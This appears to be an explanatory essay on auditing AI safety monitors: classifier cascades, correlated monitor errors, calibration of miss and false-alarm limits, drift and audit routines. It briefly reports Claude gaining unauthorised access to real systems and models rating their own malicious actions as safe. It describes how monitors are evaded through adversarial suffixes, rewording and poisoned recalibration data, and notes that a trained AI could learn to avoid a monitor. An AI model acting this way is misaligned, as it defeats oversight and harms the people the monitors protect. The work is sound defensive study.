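Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its models from helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The previous design had one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. The new classifier was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run.

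They then put a smaller classifier, which used about a third as much compute, in front of the large one. The smaller classifier read all traffic and escalated about 10% of it. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient large classifier.

In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activations. It adds almost no computation because the model already computes those activations. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system uses an eighth as much computation as the first cascade and about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

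The researchers ran the final system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, where its flags did not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for the original system. The next table shows how they compared all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Cost relative to the previous design | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
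|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The cascade explains little of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, since the rebuilt version of the previous design refused only 0.073%. The first cascade refused slightly less than the final one. The probe's clear benefit was that it reduced compute.

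The evidence on missed detections is more limited. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If the true rate were the same as the previous design's, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could explain much of the improvement. These rates also don't measure the share of real harmful requests that the system misses.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier reduced misses on recorded attacks. For escalated traffic, the final system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so a high score from one can make up for a middling score from the other. Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with each system set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The probe and the small classifier together missed fewer harmful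 answers than either alone, and fewer than two separate classifiers combined. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Averaging can't recover an exchange that the probe never escalates, so the probe's threshold still puts a floor under the miss rate.

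### How often language models make the same mistakes

A probe uses activations that a separate classifier doesn't receive, but monitors built on different language models usually read the same text, and such models often fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

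*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When models graded answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A monitor whose mistakes resemble the agent's may therefore be lenient about the errors it should catch.

Three studies measured the correlation between the errors of language models acting as judges, a task close to monitoring. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the judges decided whether one statement follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), they chose the better of two responses, and in *SynthAVE* (2026), they checked product labels. The last column of the table is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), the number of independent judges whose average would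 be as precise as that of the *n* correlated judges.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from 7 model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from 5 small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The evidence is mixed on whether using a different company's model helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Among the strongest models, Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.42 between models from different companies.

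The last column describes averages and majority votes. If one alarm is enough, the system misses a problem only when every monitor misses it. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas multiplying their separate error rates predicts 0.04 items. Still, the best single judge was wrong on 28% of items, so requiring only one correct judge would cut failures to about 5%.

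*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap. A majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, compared with 9.5% for the best model, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. Unlike a majority vote, a parallel stack can catch a problem that only one monitor detects, although its false alarms add up.

A strong monitor and a weaker one may make fewer errors in common than two strong ones. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok were each wrong about 8% of the time. By the formula for two monitors, a pair of them whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on 4.8% of items. The small open models were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strongest models. A small model and a strong one would therefore both be wrong on about 3.6% of items. The weaker model would also raise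 more false alarms, so the operator should compare pairs at the same total false alarm rate.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) suggest a way to look for such pairs without labelled failures. They measured how much structure two models' answers share by compressing the raw texts together. Among 38 models, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was about half as high in the pairs that shared the least structure as in the pairs that shared the most. The relationship was fairly weak, so the measure can help an operator choose candidate pairs but can't replace a test on bad sessions.

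### A test of a whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a weakly protected open model with 100 harmful requests, adapting the wording to whichever safeguards were in place. A separate classifier was by far the strongest safeguard and let 3% of the requests succeed on its own. The full stack let 2% succeed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Without that classifier, the other six together let 57% succeed. The researchers had predicted 47% by counting the requests that succeeded against each of the six separately. In the four pairs they tested, adding the weaker safeguard to the stronger one brought no measurable benefit. How readily the unprotected model complied with each request accounted for about 71% of the correlation among the six, so safeguards that worked in very different ways still failed on the same requests.

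The false alarms did accumulate. The full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% that drew a refusal when the researchers tested the safeguards one at a time. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or input, which makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. The bounds for parallel stacks and cascades assume that adding one monitor doesn't change what the others read or how the agent behaves.

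### Calibrating a limit on misses

An operator can limit misses directly by calibrating on bad sessions instead of good ones. Schirmer and colleagues do this with conformal risk control, the method they also use for false alarms:

1. Collect *n* labelled bad sessions and record the highest score in each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the sessions whose highest score falls below it. Call this number *A*.
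3. Choose the highest threshold for which (*A* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most the permitted miss rate.

Good sessions don't affect the threshold, because a miss can occur only in a bad session. With 18 bad sessions and a 20% limit, *A* can be at most 2, so the threshold is the third-lowest score among the bad sessions.

This limit holds on average over possible calibration sets. To certify a particular threshold with 95% confidence, the operator can use the exact binomial bound from earlier, counting misses instead of false alarms. A monitor that misses none of 14 held-out bad sessions has a certified miss rate of at most 20%. Certifying a limit of 10% takes 29 sessions without a miss, and 5% takes 59.

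The same test works for a whole stack. The operator runs every monitor on the labelled bad sessions and counts the sessions that trigger no final alarm. This measures joint misses directly, so the operator doesn't have to estimate correlations.

A limit on misses does not limit false alarms. For a monitor whose scores rise by three standard deviations on bad behaviour, a 10% miss rate requires a threshold that flags 4.3% of good sessions. That one monitor would then raise about 430 false alarms a day instead of five. Schirmer and colleagues likewise found high false alarm rates when they set a low limit on misses. An operator who needs both limits can choose the lowest threshold that meets the false alarm limit and test its miss rate on bad sessions. If the miss rate is too high, no other threshold will meet both limits.

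The limit also depends on the mix of bad sessions. If nine in ten are password leaks and the rest are deletions, a stack can meet a 10% limit while missing every deletion. The operator therefore needs a separate set of bad sessions for each kind of behaviour. For 20 kinds and a 10% limit, that means at least 580 bad sessions in total.

Real traffic can't supply them. Sessions the monitors flagged can't be used to measure misses, because they exclude every miss. Reviewers would have to read randomly chosen sessions, and at 100 a day they would find one bad session every 100 days on average. Finding 14 would take nearly four years, and finding 14 destructive deletions would take about 77 years if these are one in 20 of the bad sessions.

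### Why staged examples may mislead

The operator therefore has to stage bad sessions, and a limit calibrated on them applies to real ones only if the monitors score both alike. Small changes in how bad behaviour looks can greatly affect whether it is caught. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe on the model's middle layer caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 100 they had reworded to evade it. Against a second method of rewording, the strong classifier let 19% of requests succeed instead of 3%.

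Testing on stored examples can also hide a bias in monitors that use the same model as the agent. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. The models often rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions.

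The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and weak or absent for stored actions from other sources. A test on stored actions can therefore show a much lower miss rate than the monitor will have in use. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect by itself, so the conversation format matters more than the label. An operator who uses the agent's own model as a monitor should start a new conversation for each check and test the monitor on bad sessions that the deployed agent produced.

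If only some real bad sessions resemble the staged ones, the operator can still state a weaker limit. Let β be the limit on misses for sessions like the staged ones, and let *s* be the smallest share of real bad sessions that the operator is confident resemble them. At worst, the monitors miss all the others, so

real miss rate ≤ sβ + (1 − s)

With β at 10% and *s* at 70%, the limit is 37%. Better results on the staged sessions could lower it only to 30%.

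## How the guarantees fail in use, and how to check them

Every guarantee so far relies on the operator's estimate, from past sessions, of how acceptable behaviour looks. For example, the deletion monitor's bets are fair only if at most 2% of steps are flagged when behaviour is good. An anytime-valid test keeps its limit on false alarms however often the operator checks the results or stops early, but not if the true rate is above 2%. At a true rate of 3%, the limit on the chance of a false alarm in a session of any length rises from 0.05% to about 0.35%. Above about 8%, the evidence grows on average even in good sessions, so any good session that runs long enough ends in a false alarm.

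Jun Wen Leong simulated this problem in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026), using a betting test that watches a safety classifier's average score, with a 5% limit on false alarms. When the test was given the true average for harmless prompts, it raised false alarms on 0% to 0.8% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. When the average was estimated from 500 prompts, the range was 1.0% to 4.5%. These rates are below 5%, but the streams were only 500 prompts long, and the effect of an error in the average has more time to build up in longer ones.

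### When traffic drifts

Calibration assumes that new good sessions resemble the ones used to calibrate. If they stop resembling them, the share of good sessions that raise alarms moves away from its target, and the distribution of scores usually shifts too. In one of Leong's tests, a drift detector calibrated on uniform harmless traffic had a false alarm rate of 4.3%. The rate was 23.4% on harmless traffic from five sources, including code and creative writing, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on this mixed traffic.

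Leong's main experiment tested how well such a detector picks up a real change. It covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of new prompts: paraphrases, Singlish, long multi-turn texts, known jailbreaks, and prompts with computer-optimised suffixes that fool a classifier. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 new ones. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, and raised an alarm if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions crossed a threshold. Each combination of classifier, prompt type and window size had 20 random variations, making 800 tests.

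All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm. Leong counted a test as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream set off none. By this measure, 86.8% of tests succeeded, and the failures were therefore all false alarms. With the shorter window, successful detections took about 40 prompts on average. With the Llama Guard classifier, detection took 94 prompts for Singlish but 28 for the optimised suffixes, so an operator can't assume the same detection delay for every kind of change.

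Real drift is probably harder to detect. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so the detector may have responded to the harmful content rather than the new wording. The change was also sudden and complete. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, new prompts had to make up 20% of traffic for the detector to have an 80% chance of detecting them. CUSUM needed only 4%, though it took about 930 prompts. But on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

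### Reweighting old calibration data

If only the mix of sessions has changed, the operator can give each calibration session a weight equal to how much more common its type has become. Suppose sessions in Spanish rise from 10% to 30% of traffic. Each Spanish calibration session then gets a weight of 3, and each of the others 0.78. If *w* is the new session's weight, its p-value is

p = (total weight of calibration sessions scoring at or above it + w) / (total weight of all calibration sessions + w)

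This is valid if the weights are right and good sessions of each type still score as they did before. It also needs more data. With 1,999 calibration sessions, a Spanish session that outscores all of them has a p-value of 3 / 2,002, or 0.15%. The operator would need about 6,000 calibration sessions for the p-value to reach 0.05%.

Prinster and colleagues (2025) turn weighted p-values into a running test, the weighted conformal test martingale. An ordinary conformal test martingale is an e-process that tends to grow when conformal p-values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it would soon raise an alarm about the extra Spanish sessions. The weighted version updates the weights as traffic arrives, so its expected value does not grow while only the mix of sessions changes. It tends to grow if familiar kinds of session start to score differently, or if sessions arrive that are unlike anything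 in the calibration set, which are the changes that call for new calibration data.

The weights are hard to estimate, as Leong found with a simpler version that starts reweighting after a drift alarm. For each prompt, it outputs a set of possible labels (safe, unsafe, both or neither) that should contain the right label 90% of the time. On paraphrased prompts, reweighting raised the actual rate from 39.5% to 78.5% for one small classifier, but by at most 1.5 percentage points for the other three. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell calibration prompts from new ones, using 768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt. For those three classifiers, the model separated the two groups perfectly, so every calibration prompt got the same minimum weight.

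Compressing each prompt to 32 numbers raised the share on known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure the gain on other kinds of change, or how often the system answered "both", which is always right but leaves the decision to a human. The invented deployment produces 1,999 good sessions in about five hours, so fresh calibration is the better remedy there, with reweighting as a stopgap until reviewers have read the highest-scoring sessions.

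Leong also lists nineteen corrections to an earlier version of the paper. Two of them fixed errors in the detectors' code. One error had let the betting test choose a bet using the result it was betting on, which no anytime-valid guarantee allows. Rerunning all 800 tests of the main experiment changed the detection rate only from 86.6% to 86.8%.

In another correction, Leong withdrew the earlier version's claim that the betting test was better than its rival at detecting weak changes. The betting test had used 500 harmless scores as its reference, and the rival only 100. When both used 500, the rival was faster at every strength of change tested. With 30% of the traffic changed, the rival took 72 prompts to detect the change and the betting test took 123.

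### Bad sessions in the calibration set

Suppose a share *q* of the calibration sessions labelled good contain destructive deletions that nobody noticed. Only a share *a* of the whole calibration set scores above a threshold at level *a*. Even if all the sessions above the threshold were bad, the monitor would flag only *a*/*q* of the bad sessions in the set. At a level of 0.05%, that is half of them if *q* is 0.1%, and one in 20 if *q* is 1%. For the monitor whose scores rise by three standard deviations on bad behaviour, a *q* of 0.1% lowers power from 39% to about 30%.

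The limit on false alarms still holds, because the contamination raises the threshold. This monitor would raise about two false alarms a day instead of five, so it would pass any test of its false alarm rate. A monitor that stays well below its false alarm budget is therefore worth checking for contamination. Reviewers can read the 20 highest-scoring calibration sessions for each of the 20 monitors in at most four days.

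Automatic recalibration on recent traffic makes the problem worse. An attacker who gets ten bad sessions a day past the monitors supplies 0.1% of the new calibration data, which raises the threshold and makes the next attack easier. The operator can keep an older calibration set that reviewers have checked, and investigate whenever the new threshold is much higher than the threshold from that set.

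### Thresholds changed after looking at alarms

After a week of complaints from reviewers, an operator may raise one threshold slightly, test it, and adjust it again if the test fails. Each new test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass. Suppose a monitor's real false alarm rate is just above 0.05% and the small adjustments hardly change it. Each time it is tested on 5,990 fresh sessions, it has a 5% chance of producing no false alarms and being wrongly certified. Over ten tests, the chance that it passes at least once is 40%.

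The operator can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first then needs 7,376 sessions without a false alarm, the second 8,762 and the third 10,148. Each attempt needs new sessions, because a threshold adjusted to avoid the false alarms in one sample can look better on that sample than it is. An auditor can spot this adjustment by checking whether many known false alarms score just below the current threshold.

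### Monitors that join, leave or fall silent

Adding five monitors at the usual 0.05% each raises the limit on false flags from 1% to 1.25% of good sessions, or 125 a day. To stay at 1%, the operator has to lower all 25 monitors to 0.04%, which requires at least 2,499 calibration sessions. With averaged e-values, if a monitor joins during a session, the operator has to take its starting value out of the existing monitors' total, because adding it on top would break the limit. If the monitors share a jointly calibrated threshold, the operator has to recalibrate it after any addition.

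Measurements of how much an extra monitor helps often leave out the false alarms it can add. When Leong added a second classifier to catch prompts that had fooled the main one, detections rose from 46 to 48 of the 49 prompts, and a third classifier added none. Leong kept each classifier's threshold fixed, so false alarms could rise with every addition.

Removing a monitor can't raise the number of false flags if the other thresholds stay the same. The danger is that a monitor stops working and no one notices, because a broken monitor raises no false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

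A monitor can also run without producing a score. Leong gave three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a limit of 16 tokens in which to rate a prompt. The models used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer for all 100 prompts. Software that treats an empty answer as "safe" would let every prompt through. With 500 tokens, the models separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. In another test, o3 scored half of the simple harmless prompts with 46 tokens but needed 117 to score half of the attacks, so a token limit that works on ordinary traffic may fail on attacks.

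### Users and models that react

An attacker changes how bad sessions look but not good ones, so the limit on false alarms still holds while power falls. Leong took 22 prompts with suffixes that had fooled one classifier and ran a drift detector on that classifier's scores. The detector missed the attack in 38 of 40 tests because the suffixes had made harmful prompts score like harmless ones.

A second classifier that the attacker has not targeted can help. Of 49 prompts that scored as safe after the attack, 37 raised an alarm because Llama Guard's scores differed enough. But an attacker who knows about both classifiers can target both. Leong tried this on two versions of the same model, and 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged got past both.

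The chance of at least one miss grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of at least one false alarm does. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts and its misses are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. If the operator suspends the account at the first alarm, the attacker succeeds only if the monitor misses the first attempt, so the chance falls to 20%, however many attempts the attacker plans. The chance rises again if the attacker can keep trying from new accounts.

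The operator can't detect evasion from alarm counts, since a fall can mean better behaviour or better hiding. Reviewing sessions at random helps when bad sessions are common enough to find. The operator can also run one monitor whose alarms go only to reviewers and lead to no immediate response. Attackers then can't learn what triggers that monitor by watching how the system reacts. If the operator also keeps the monitor's scores out of training, an AI system being trained can't learn to avoid it.

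### Verdicts that arrive late

A wiped backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and the arrival of its true label the "blind period". During this period, an operator can watch only indirect signs, such as changes in scores or inputs.

Solozobov tested such signs on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. Combined, the signs detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which the inputs looked the same and only their relation to fraud had changed. No method could detect those cases without labels. Fraudsters exploit this by keeping their transactions similar to legitimate ones.

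Late labels also distort the trend in misses. Suppose half of all wiped backups come to light within 30 days, and half of the remainder in each 30 days after that. At the end of a month, the operator knows of only about 28% of that month's misses. Even if nothing has changed, that month will seem to have less than a third as many misses as a month from last year. The operator should count misses by the date of the session and compare months only after each has had the same amount of time for misses to come to light.

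### An audit routine

An auditor can check for most of these failures in four steps:

1. Recount the family. List every monitor, the action each alarm triggers and the number of sessions that each monitor actually scored, and compare that number with the system's own traffic logs.
2. Re-measure false alarms. Draw 10,000 recent sessions at random from the logs, have reviewers read the flagged ones and count the false flags.
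3. Plant known test cases. Send staged bad sessions of every kind through every route into the system, including contractor accounts and internal tools, and count how many set off the right alarm.
4. Check the log of changes. Every new threshold, monitor or calibration set should have an entry with its date, its reason, the data that someone had seen beforehand and the error it spends.

In the second step, about 80 or fewer false flags support a claimed limit of 1%, and 118 or more are strong evidence against it. A number in between is inconclusive. The auditor should also check new customers and new features separately, because the overall rate can be within the limit even when one group's rate is far higher.

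The log for the invented deployment might look like this. The operator starts below the 1% budget to leave room for changes, and allows a 5% risk that any certificate is wrong.

| Change | Limit on false flags per session | Certificate risk spent | False flags allowed in 10,000 fresh sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch with 20 monitors at 0.04% each | 0.80% | 2.5% | 80 |
| Deletion monitor moved to 0.08% | 0.84% | 1.25% | 77 |
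| Two monitors added at 0.04% each | 0.92% | 0.625% | 75 |
| One monitor at 0.04% removed | 0.88% | None | No new test |

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows why the recount comes first. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff came across them while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case among them.

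Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that this stage flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding four known cases out of four is weak evidence that the search misses few cases, because by the binomial formula it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. All four also came from tests built by one partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble any case the search missed. Planted cases of other kinds would have tested the search better.

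### Judging monitoring from a report

Outside reviewers often can't carry out these steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, with sections on evaluations of its automated monitoring and on important limitations. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

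Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

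A reviewer in this position can check the arithmetic and the reasoning, but can't draw fresh sessions or plant a test case. Wider access can change the task considerably. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

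Auditors need specific claims to test, as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or refute. False alarm rates are one of the easier places to start. A company could state that its monitors flag at most 1% of good sessions, name the monitors and thresholds, and give the dates and number of the sessions behind the figure. An auditor with access to the logs could then test the claim on one day's traffic.
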